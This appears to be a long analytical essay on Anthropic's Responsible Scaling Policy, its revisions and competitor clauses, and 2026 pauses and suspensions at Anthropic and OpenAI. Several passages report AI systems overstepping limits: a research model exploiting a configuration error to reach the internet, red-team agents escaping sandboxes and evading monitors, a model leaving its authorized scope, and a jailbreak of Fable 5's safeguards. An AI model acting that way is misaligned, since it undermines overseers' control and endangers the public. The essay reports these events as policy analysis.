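If he is right about the mechanism, the safeguards may have depended more on a public target than on the release condition. A company could then get much of the same effect by announcing a goal and a date.

Karnofsky is less positive about security. The policy led Anthropic to build up its security staff and concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He worries that this focus diverted effort and delayed many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

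Nearly all of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. Anthropic was evaluating its own policy. Karnofsky helped invent such policies, works for the company and is married to its president. He is also unsure whether the jailbreak work was worth all the effort it took, which makes his account more credible. But even an honest insider can only guess what colleagues would have done under a different policy.

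### Other explanations

A company has commercial reasons to prevent its model from helping a terrorist. An attack would badly damage its reputation, and business customers might leave long before any regulator acted. These reasons could explain why a developer built some protection against biological misuse, but they explain the particular form it took less convincingly. Anthropic organized its safeguards around the criteria in its policy and wrote a long report to show that it had met them, which suggests that the policy at least influenced what it built.

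Expected regulation is another possible cause. California came close to requiring safety tests while Anthropic was building its classifiers. But the laws that passed later mainly require developers to follow their own frameworks. Anthropic also describes a political climate that had moved toward competitiveness and growth, with little federal progress on safety. The prospect of regulation probably gave companies some reason to prepare, but none of these laws required a biology classifier by May 2025.

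Some of the safeguards would have come without the commitments. When Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 security in October 2024, it said many of the measures were already in place to strengthen its ASL-2 controls. Good access controls and prompt software updates protect a company's trade secrets as well as the public. The commitment did more to bring about the classifiers, which use computing power and annoy some paying customers.

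### Comparing dates

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and released Claude Opus 4 with biology classifiers 20 months later. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and had a comparable monitor in place by the launch of ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025, eight weeks after Opus 4. The commitments may have caused these safeguards, but the dates fit equally well with both companies responding to their models becoming worryingly good at biology at about the same time.

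Anthropic also credits its policy with influencing rivals. It says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, although Google DeepMind's came after eight. It also says that "some companies" have since introduced classifiers against biological weapons, but does not name the companies or give dates. Rivals may have copied Anthropic, but METR and governments at the Seoul summit were promoting the same idea. A framework is only a promise to build safeguards, so its publication date does not show when the safeguards were in place.

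A proper comparison requires developers that made no such commitment, and few are suitable. Developers of open-weight models don't qualify, because they could not have kept a classifier in place even if they had promised to.

Cybersecurity allows a rough comparison within one company, because Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic still built guardrails for its Mythos-class models before releasing one to everyone, so it did not need a written threshold to build them. If critics are right about GPT-5.3-Codex, a written threshold is also not always enough to ensure safeguards.

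The Mythos case does not prove that the ASL-3 commitment was unnecessary. By the time of Mythos, Anthropic had been running classifiers for a year, and the people and systems behind them probably made the new guardrails easier to build. If so, the ASL-3 commitment on biology also helped in cybersecurity, and comparing the two fields would understate its effect.

### Changes to the standard before Claude Opus 4

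Anthropic revised its policy three times between first publishing it and releasing Opus 4. Some changes made the policy stricter by adding thresholds for AI research and for help to state weapons programs, along with new internal reports on capabilities and safeguards. Others relaxed the rules, and Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog at the end of the policy.

| Version | What Anthropic relaxed | Its reason |
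|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 15, 2024 | Early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help would lead to more testing, not automatically to stricter safeguards | Such abilities, at the level first considered, would not need ASL-3 |
| 2.0, October 15, 2024 | Full tests every six months of accumulated improvements instead of every three | The shorter interval favored frequent tests over better ones |
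| 2.1, March 31, 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Thresholds do not fall into neat levels |
| 2.2, May 14, 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers employees who can get access to systems that process the weights | Theft by these employees adds little to the risks that ASL-3 addresses |

Anthropic lengthened the testing interval after finishing one round of tests three days late. The delay was a trivial breach, and the company's explanation is sensible. The May 14 change is harder to excuse because it came only eight days before the first release under the standard.

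In version 2.1, Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk". Version 2.2 narrowed this to "basic insider risk" and excluded sophisticated insiders, whom it defined by their access rather than their skill. Under this definition, an engineer of ordinary ability counts as sophisticated if they can request temporary access to the relevant systems, but an expert hacker on the staff without such access does not.

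Anthropic defended the change by citing the dangers that trigger ASL-3. It argued that the threat from biological and chemical weapons depends on many people having access to a model without safeguards, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than theft of the weights. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so in its view insider theft adds little to the total risk. For models that can automate junior AI research, Anthropic was mainly worried about sabotage by the model itself, which does not require theft.

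This argument is reasonable about how often theft might happen but weak about its consequences. One employee could give everyone an unguarded model by putting the weights on the internet, and Anthropic could not patch those copies as it patches a jailbreak. The standard also still covers criminal groups, which often break into companies through an employee's account. If the controls cannot stop an engineer from taking the weights, they may not stop someone who has taken over that engineer's login. A stolen model that could do junior research work would also be valuable to a less careful developer.

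Karnofsky recalls that people at Anthropic disagreed about what the earlier standard meant. Some thought it required the company to stop even skilled employees with authorized access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it set a lower bar, which he thinks Anthropic probably met even without its limits on outgoing data. The amendment settled the disagreement in favor of the lower bar. If the time available determined what was realistic, the release schedule helped to set the standard.

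A more innocent explanation is that Anthropic had to write a report showing that it met the standard, which may have forced it to define a term it had left vague. The published policies do not show whether the company could have met the stricter reading, so the suspicion that it loosened the standard in order to pass is unproven. But a company that finds an ambiguity days before a launch has a strong reason to resolve it in its own favor. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, propose amendments and also decide whether the safeguards are good enough. The board must approve any amendment after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which gives some protection against abuse.

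The May change affected only security. Anthropic did not relax the deployment standard that week, so the change does not weaken the evidence that the policy led Anthropic to introduce the classifiers sooner.

### The promise to define ASL-4

On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, the journalist Garrison Lovely accused it of abandoning a promise in his article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025). In the first version of its policy, Anthropic had promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The purpose of describing the next danger and the tests for it in advance was to make it harder for the company to adjust the description to suit a model it wanted to sell.

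A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the safety levels worked. After he published the article, Anthropic added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the next level, and that the current policy lacked these.

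Lovely is right that Anthropic altered the promise. The company did so on March 31, 2025, more than seven weeks before the release, not in the May 14 revision. In the changelog to version 2.1, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance. Instead, it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to a higher set of safeguards.

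The word "quietly" is partly fair. Anyone who read to the end of the policy could find the change, but Anthropic left it out of the summary on its public page of revisions, where it described version 2.1 as "minor updates". Lovely later corrected his article to say that a document linked from that page discussed the change.

Anthropic therefore did not break the rule in force when it released Opus 4, but it had withdrawn the promise shortly before the first release the promise would have covered. When the company then announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4, outsiders had a published threshold but no tests set in advance to check the claim against. Lovely considered the change to insider security the more significant retreat.

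### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

A developer can also keep the standard unchanged but decide that it does not apply. GovAI lists this problem among the reasons for Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. This could mislead the public about the risk.

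Karnofsky expected the higher thresholds to require protection against state-backed thieves, which he thought Anthropic could achieve in the time available only by pausing or slowing almost to a stop. Finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could have badly damaged the company, with little visible benefit to the public. He says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, but he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

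A simple calculation shows when the incentive matters. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, C the cost to the company of declaring that it has, and L the company's loss if it denies a crossing that turns out to be real. A company that considers only its own interests declares the threshold crossed when

p × L > C, or p > C/L.

Suppose L is 100. If the safeguards are nearly ready and C is 5, the company declares the threshold crossed once it sees more than a 5 percent chance. If declaring means a long pause and C is 60, it waits until the chance is above 60 percent. If C is more than 100, it never makes the declaration. (The numbers are invented.)

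This may help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI were so cautious in 2025. Their safeguards were ready, so they lost little by treating a model as dangerous when they were unsure. At a higher threshold, the same companies could behave quite differently and still consider themselves just as honest. Preparing safeguards early therefore also makes it easier for a company to admit that a model may be dangerous, because it has less to lose by doing so.

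Anthropic's rule required the stricter safeguards unless tests placed a model safely below the threshold. This limits this problem only if the company judges the tests strictly. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's first threshold for automating AI research, defined as the ability to fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It acknowledged that ruling out this ability was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

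Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. GovAI reports that Anthropic replaced its two thresholds for AI research with a single one, close to the old upper level, for a model that could compress two years of progress into one. If a model had crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks of misalignment to acceptable levels, and it no longer promises to make that case.

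The sequence looks bad, but it does not prove evasion. Anthropic openly described its uncertainty, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the threshold did not require one. A company trying to hide that its model had crossed the threshold would be unlikely to draw attention to how close the model was.

Weaker consequences should make a developer's risk assessments more candid, as Karnofsky expects of the new policy, but they also give the developer less reason to develop safeguards quickly. GovAI points out that an escape clause does not avoid this dilemma, because a company that wants to use it has a reason to argue that its own model adds little risk. The consequences could stay strong if an outside body, rather than the company facing them, decided whether a model had crossed a threshold.

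### Evidence that would identify the effect

Internal plans would be the most direct evidence. If Anthropic's schedules from before September 2023 planned strong biology classifiers for 2027 and later schedules planned them for 2025, the policy would be a likely cause, especially if staff cited it when they moved the date. Records of hiring and computing budgets would also help. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to take up roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees, so an auditor could compare the share of employees working on security before and after the commitment.

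Researchers could also compare fields in which a company has a rule with fields in which it doesn't. Suppose Developer A has a rule for biology but not for cybersecurity, and takes two months to build safeguards after the first worrying tests in biology and eight in cybersecurity. Developer B has neither rule and takes seven months and nine. A is six months faster in biology than in cybersecurity, while B is two months faster, so the rule accounts for four months of A's lead if nothing else differs between them. (These figures are also invented.)

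Developers with frameworks usually differ from those without in other ways too. Only about a dozen developers have frameworks, and each chose to adopt one. As in the seat belt studies, that choice can make the comparison misleading, because companies that were already worried about biological weapons may have been more likely both to write a rule and to build the safeguards.

Other evidence could show whether a company's standard changed over time. An auditor could test the safeguards against both the wording that applied when training began and the wording on launch day. Before learning what the company decided, outside experts could record whether they think a model has crossed a threshold. If the company repeatedly judged its models to be just below thresholds that the experts thought the models had crossed, its incentives would be a likely explanation.

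Anthropic's newer policy offers a further test because it separates public goals from permission to release. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company sets safety targets and grades its progress, but missing a target does not automatically stop a launch. By April 2, 2026, less than six weeks after publishing the first roadmap, Anthropic had launched ambitious security research projects and written an internal report on data retention, meeting two goals that did not require a finished safeguard. It also finished a harder target early, an automated search for jailbreaks. If Anthropic keeps meeting goals of that kind on time, publicity and pressure from its leaders may be enough to bring safeguards forward. If it falls behind on the hard goals while continuing to launch models, that would suggest that the release condition had mattered more than Karnofsky believes.

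## What the permission is worth if the developer will not refuse

A rule that permits release once safeguards exist restrains a developer only if the developer would hold the model back without them. If the developer would launch with or without safeguards, the rule has no effect on the decision.

The permission's worth depends on how likely the developer is to withhold a model whose safeguards are not ready. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the safeguards will be ready by the launch date, and that the developer will certainly launch if they are. If the developer never launches without them, the outsider can conclude from a launch that they were ready. If it withholds an unready model half the time, a launch raises the outsider's estimate to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 75 percent. If it never withholds a model, the estimate stays at 60 percent, because the developer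 would have launched either way.

The company's incentive to finish the safeguards also depends on q. Let V be the value of the launch and K the cost of finishing the safeguards. Without safeguards the company still launches with probability 1 − q, so finishing them raises its expected earnings by q × V. If V is 100 and K is 20, finishing them is worth the cost once q is above 20 percent, so a promise can give the company a reason to do the work even if the company is far from certain to keep it.

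The embarrassment of missing a public safety target also gives the company a reason to finish the safeguards. If avoiding that embarrassment is worth E to the company, it finishes them when q × V + E is greater than K, which can be true even if q is zero. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it weakened its promise to withhold models and relied more on the embarrassment of missing public goals.

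### The old pledge and its exceptions

Anthropic's earlier policy implied that it would pause both development and deployment if it could not keep the risks acceptable. But GovAI points out that the policy always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help to prevent it. In the second version, it covered a much more ordinary situation. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

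All of the old commitments were therefore conditional in principle, but the rewrite mattered because it changed the default. Anthropic used to promise strict safeguards, which it could relax if it could point to a careless rival. It now promises lighter ones, and stricter ones only if it has a clear lead or its rivals have strict safeguards too.

This matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing. Anthropic wrote that in many cases it would not have enough information to determine whether one of its scenarios applied. When it doesn't know what rivals are doing, the lighter standard applies under the new policy, whereas the strict standard applied under the old one.

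### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations to the industry. The two are similar for known chemical and biological weapons, and they differ most for AI that could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, especially in AI.

| Source of danger | What Anthropic recommends to every developer | What Anthropic plans to do by itself |
|---|---|---|
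| Users and thieves | A strong argument that none of them, even with a leading state's backing, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Ambitious research projects on security, and a better internal search for jailbreaks |
| Insiders | A strong argument that the model would not significantly help malicious staff cause a catastrophe, even those with the fullest access | Logs of all critical development work, which AI systems search for problems |
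| The model itself | A strong argument that it has no dangerous goals or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Systematic assessments of its behavior and tendencies |

Because the recommendations describe results and Anthropic's plan describes work, Anthropic could carry out the whole plan and still have a model that meets none of the recommendations. The recommended security is roughly RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to stop state-level thieves from taking the weights and was previously Anthropic's own standard for ASL-4. GovAI adds that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to carry out its plan.

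The two remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors. One applies when Anthropic is in the lead, and the other applies when all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards. The first lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead, and a pause would shrink that lead if rivals kept working. If Anthropic paused while four months ahead, it could therefore resume after about four months, even if the safeguards were still unfinished.

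In a third case, a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. GovAI welcomes this as support for a "race to the top". The promise is useful for low-cost improvements, but it does not cover a safeguard that would cost Anthropic much more than it cost the competitor.

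Two kinds of document replace the hard requirements. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals, which Anthropic may change but will try not to weaken merely because it is failing to meet them. Anthropic moves goals it has completed or substantially changed to a public archive, so outsiders can compare the old wording with the outcome. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could also have promised minimum staffing or spending for these goals, or required the board to approve deploying models above a certain capability. Neither commitment would have been much of a burden, and both are easier to check than a promise to be ambitious.

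Anthropic's Risk Reports appear every three to six months and assess the company's models together. The August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on misaligned models into eight claims, including that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also lists ways the case could be wrong, such as that the models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarizes METR's response to a risk report as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

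Outsiders can dispute much more in these reports than in a list of safeguards. But even if a report concludes that a model poses a high risk, Anthropic can still go ahead if it explains why and gets the necessary approvals. GovAI doubts that such a report would cause the same public reaction as a broken promise to pause.

### Changes up to July 2026

Anthropic had revised the new policy four times by July. In April it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases that the appendix does not cover. It described that month's changes as mostly clarifications. The addition means that the appendix is not a complete list of reasons to pause, but Anthropic could still consider pausing and decide against it.

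A second revision in April made reviews more independent by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. But a change in July weakened a commitment to employees. Anthropic had promised to share unredacted reports with all staff who have regular clearance, and now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and give the rest a version with minimal redactions. It cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. It also promised to disclose every redaction in the public version.

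The threshold for automated AI research has changed more than once. Since July, a model crosses it in either of two ways:

- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI capabilities are advancing twice as fast as they otherwise would, and twice as fast as in any earlier extended period without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the doubling and that progress will speed up further.

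Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace would require an 81-fold gain in a year. Anthropic also decided that a constant pace would not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. It reasoned that AI might then only be offsetting other obstacles, so there would be little reason to expect a runaway acceleration.

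That is a sensible way to detect runaway progress, but AI could do much of a company's research, and gain many opportunities for sabotage, before the overall pace doubled. The policy has a separate threshold for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, but once a model crosses it, Anthropic itself plans to describe the risk and its monitoring in the Risk Reports. Anthropic also expects to meet its recommendation on sabotage, but does not guarantee that it will.

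### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's clause resembles Anthropic's old one. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI starts from its full requirements and may lower them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

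These conditions prevent OpenAI from weakening its safeguards without saying so, which makes the clause better than a general appeal to competition. But it is easy to be more protective than a rival with almost no safeguards, and OpenAI decides for itself whether the overall risk would rise.

Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion in version 2.0 of its framework, also from 2025, by writing that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some safeguards have much less value to society unless the whole field applies them. This is true of protection against theft, because a thief who cannot steal one company's model may steal another's. The argument gives a company less reason to drop a safeguard against a capability that only its own model has.

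| Clause | Starting point | What can change it | Conditions on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second version | Full safeguards | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic presses for regulation |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | The company's own plan | A clear lead, or strong safeguards at all relevant competitors | The leader's delay ends when the lead does |
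| OpenAI, 2025 | Full safeguards | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Public notice, no meaningful rise in overall risk, and more protection than the rival offers |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 | Full protocols | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | None specified |

So all three companies had made their safeguards depend partly on their rivals before Anthropic dropped its pledge. Anthropic is unusual because it reversed the default.

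### The case for dropping the pledge

Anthropic's main defense is that a lone pause could hand the lead to less careful developers. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks some companies not far behind would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He expects the pause would help them raise money and recruit, while Anthropic would look deluded and alarmist. He also argues that a company in the lead is more credible when it proposes that everyone slow down, because nobody can accuse it of trying to stop a race it is losing.

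GovAI accepts that the collective problem is real but sees more value in a pause as a signal. A company that gave up revenue because it considered its own model too dangerous would offer costly evidence of its beliefs, which might push governments to act. The disagreement is mainly about how politicians and rivals would respond. Karnofsky thinks a lone pause could be right in some future circumstances, but he doubts that anyone could define them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

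The argument about rivals applies whenever a less careful competitor is close behind, however dangerous the leader's own model is. Nathan Calvin of Encode included both the new policy and Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place" in a list of criticisms that thezvi reproduced in October. If safety work requires first place, a developer in a close race can never stop without putting that work at risk.

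A second defense is that one company alone may be unable to meet the higher standards. RAND has written that its highest level of security, Level 5, is not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community. This gives good reason to doubt that Anthropic could reach that level while developing models quickly. But under an if-then commitment, a developer that cannot build the safeguard delays the model. The pledge therefore still applied, although it would have been expensive to keep.

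Anthropic's defenders can also point out that the company did not lower any existing safeguards. GovAI confirms this, and it matters to anyone worried about the models already on sale. But the pledge was most important for future models that would need stronger safeguards.

GovAI thinks Anthropic had three options: keep the pledge and pause, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly. GovAI prefers the third, partly because an exception would tempt the company to play down its risk. Karnofsky concedes that waiting to invoke the exception would not obviously have been wrong. Waiting would have preserved some chance of a pause, but Anthropic would have gone on advertising a promise its leaders did not expect to keep.

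### Whether it was ever a commitment

Critics reply that a company hasn't made a commitment if it can rewrite the terms as soon as they become inconvenient. They also distinguish between adjusting the safeguards based on experience and removing the promise to wait for them. Anthropic had called its policy a living document, but a reader could reasonably have expected only adjustments.

One critic reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, as Ulysses was bound to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens. GovAI also found that Anthropic gave the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct it. Some people said they relied on that impression when choosing where to work. Karnofsky has seen few specific examples of this, but he thinks there is probably some truth in it.

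Karnofsky replies that he always expected the idea to work mainly through regulation, and that a voluntary pause was not among his core goals. He had described escape clauses openly in his 2024 paper and in METR's original proposal. He now wishes that Anthropic's first policy had not come across so strongly as a promise to act alone.

This answers the charge that Karnofsky changed his story, and even the critic who recalls the talk of the mast accepts that he was consistent. It is a weaker defense of Anthropic, whose pledge already had an exception for when a rival was passing a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic removed the pledge without using that exception, while acknowledging that the competitive situation it feared had not yet arisen.

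The removal is also more harmful because Karnofsky relies on regulation. California and New York mostly require companies to follow the frameworks they write for themselves. If a company deletes a demanding promise before a law makes it binding, regulators have less to enforce and lawmakers have less existing practice to copy.

Still, the critics go too far when they say the policy was "never a commitment". To change it, Anthropic needed its board's approval and had to publish the new text, and it lost the trust of some of its supporters. A company has some reason to keep a promise that is hard to abandon, so q was probably above zero. The critics are right that the next promise will be worth less, because outsiders now know that Anthropic is willing to abandon a promise despite these difficulties.

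### Refusals in 2026

On the pessimistic view, developers will carry on when their safeguards are not good enough. Several decisions in 2026 count against this view. In each case, it matters whether a rule written in advance required the company to stop or its leaders chose to.

In August, OpenAI halted some work on GPT-6 Astra because its framework required safeguards for a Critical model even during development. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks that month, after the attack on Hugging Face, although no published threshold required it to.

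In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and stopped using them internally for a time, which delayed its research and future products. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its closed research environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI did not find a route that they could trivially exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors.

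OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. The decision looks discretionary, since OpenAI's published explanation concerned the incident and the repairs, not a capability threshold. OpenAI also decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

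The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to the kind of refusal the pledge was about, because OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October. Reuters (2026) relayed the news on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI's thresholds mainly concern what a model can do, whereas this problem concerned how it behaved, so judgment is again the likelier explanation for the decision. The gap in OpenAI's product line was short. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish news article, links to a report from November 17, about seven weeks later, that OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra.

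Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from August 31, that it had also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its policy promised a delay only in the two competitive situations described in the appendix, so this decision was also discretionary.

| Decision | Rule or discretion? | How long it lasted |
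|---|---|---|
| OpenAI halts non-compliant work on Astra, August | Mostly rule | Some jobs were still on hold after 11 days |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning, August | Discretion | Two weeks, and until August 28 for the largest run |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September | Apparently discretion | 11 days |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Probably discretion | A successor followed after about seven weeks |
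| Anthropic pauses some training environments, by August | Discretion | Several weeks |

Both companies have refused to proceed even when this meant a real sacrifice, so the strong form of the pessimistic view is wrong. But they could have made most of these refusals without any published commitment. The refusals are therefore more reassuring about the companies' leaders in 2026 than about their rules, because outsiders cannot predict how leaders will use their discretion, and a new chief executive might use it differently. All the known delays were also short. They show that q can be high when a repair takes weeks, but they are weak evidence about q when a safeguard would take a year.

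Amodei made a similar case for Anthropic when he answered Calvin in October. He listed costly choices, including delaying Mythos, aggressively filtering biology requests and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agrees that these cost Anthropic a lot, but adds that other considerations left it little choice in several cases. The list is good evidence that Anthropic is willing to give up money, but weaker evidence that it would give up its place at the front, which a long pause would require.

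A harder test may already have begun. A Techkoll article, written by AI and reviewed by an editor, cites a Financial Times report that, the day before its stock market flotation, Anthropic announced it had activated part of its policy. The article also cites CASRAI, a research administration organization, as finding that Anthropic changed its filing with the US securities regulator. The company had written that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for greatly accelerated AI development, and by November 10 it had changed this to "has met".

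If these second-hand reports are right, probably neither promise to delay applies. OpenAI had just launched another model, so Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that no competitor would soon reach the same level. It would also struggle to find strong evidence that every such competitor had contained the risk. The policy would still require an external review if Anthropic significantly redacted a Risk Report covering the model, but Anthropic would decide for itself whether to slow down.

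Anthropic has apparently made some use of that freedom, since Mathur reported in November that it had delayed its next model until January. In his essay that month, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued for slowing down enough to proceed safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but did not say what evidence would convince it.

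## Withdrawing permission after safeguards are circumvented

A developer that releases a dangerous model because its safeguards work should reconsider the release if they stop working. Revocation is the full or partial withdrawal of permission to deploy a released model. It is more disruptive than a pause in training or a postponed launch, because customers already use the model and may have built products on it.

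Whether a commitment requires revocation depends on when it applies. Suppose a rule forbids deploying a model with a dangerous capability unless certain safeguards are in place. If the rule applies for as long as the model is available, deployment is forbidden again once the safeguards fail. If it applies only to the launch decision, a developer that had the safeguards in place at launch has no further duty under the rule.

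Safeguards can still be adequate after a jailbreak. When Anthropic argued that its ASL-3 safeguards were adequate, it expected some jailbreaks to become public and relied on rapid response to close them. A developer should reconsider its decision to deploy when a finding contradicts an assumption behind that decision, such as that universal jailbreaks are rare or that most repairs take only days. Because a developer can make its assumptions too loose for any finding to contradict, it should state before launch which findings would lead it to restrict or suspend the model.

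### Four ways to respond

| Response | When it is suitable | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the safeguards while the model stays available | The bypass is narrow, gives little dangerous help and has a quick fix | Attackers can use the bypass until the repair works |
| Restrict some functions or users | The danger comes from one subject or one group of users | Legitimate users lose part of the model |
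| Suspend the model | The bypass is broad or gives severe help, and no restriction would contain it | Everyone loses the model, including people who use it for defense |
| Withdraw the model permanently | The developer sees no prospect of an adequate repair | The benefits of the model are lost for good |

A simple calculation shows how these considerations interact. Let h be the expected daily harm from leaving the bypass open, b the daily benefit that users would lose in a suspension, T the number of days a repair takes and F the one-time cost of disrupting everyone's work. Suspension is better than leaving the model available during the repair when

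(h − b) × T > F.

Suppose h is 5, b is 3 and F is 20. Suspension is then worthwhile only if the repair takes more than 10 days. If h is less than b, it is never worthwhile, however long the repair takes. (The numbers are invented.)

The value of h is higher when the bypass is broader or the help it unlocks is more dangerous. If other models already give the same help, h is lower because attackers gain little from the bypass. h may also rise from day to day as more people learn the technique, which is a reason to act early.

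Restricting a deployment can be better than suspending it or leaving the bypass open. If blocking one function removes 80 percent of the harm and 10 percent of the benefit, the daily loss is 1.3, compared with 3 for suspension and 5 for doing nothing. But a developer seldom knows h or T on the day it learns of a bypass, so a short suspension can be reasonable while it finds out, even if the bypass later turns out to be minor.

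### What the companies have promised

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would withdraw a model if the required safeguards were late and its interim measures failed. The same reasoning supports withdrawing a model whose safeguards stop working.

When a safety case changes in important ways, Google DeepMind's review reopens the deployment decision but does not require a particular outcome. OpenAI's promise about deploying models with High capability leaves unclear whether keeping a model on sale counts as deploying it.

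Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on July 24, lists the company's protections against biological and chemical misuse. The list includes classifiers, a bug bounty and rapid-response options for jailbreaks, but does not mention suspending the model. Anthropic also explains that once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, it matters less whether a model has crossed it, so the company may discuss that question in less detail. This is sensible while the safeguards work. If they fail, the company needs to know how dangerous the model is without them, which it may have stopped investigating.

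### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one base model as both Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was open to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few approved organizations for defensive cybersecurity. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the cyber safeguards. Its own teams, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

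The government knew about the release in advance. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had received approval to deploy Fable 5, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that the government had not objected.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted the administration that evening or the next morning.

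The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on June 12. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said that in a 1 p.m. call, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and no details of the threat.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue (*They screwed us*, 2026). In *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a reposted press report, officials recalled that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw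 the model. If their account is accurate, each side may have described the same conversation in the way that suited it.

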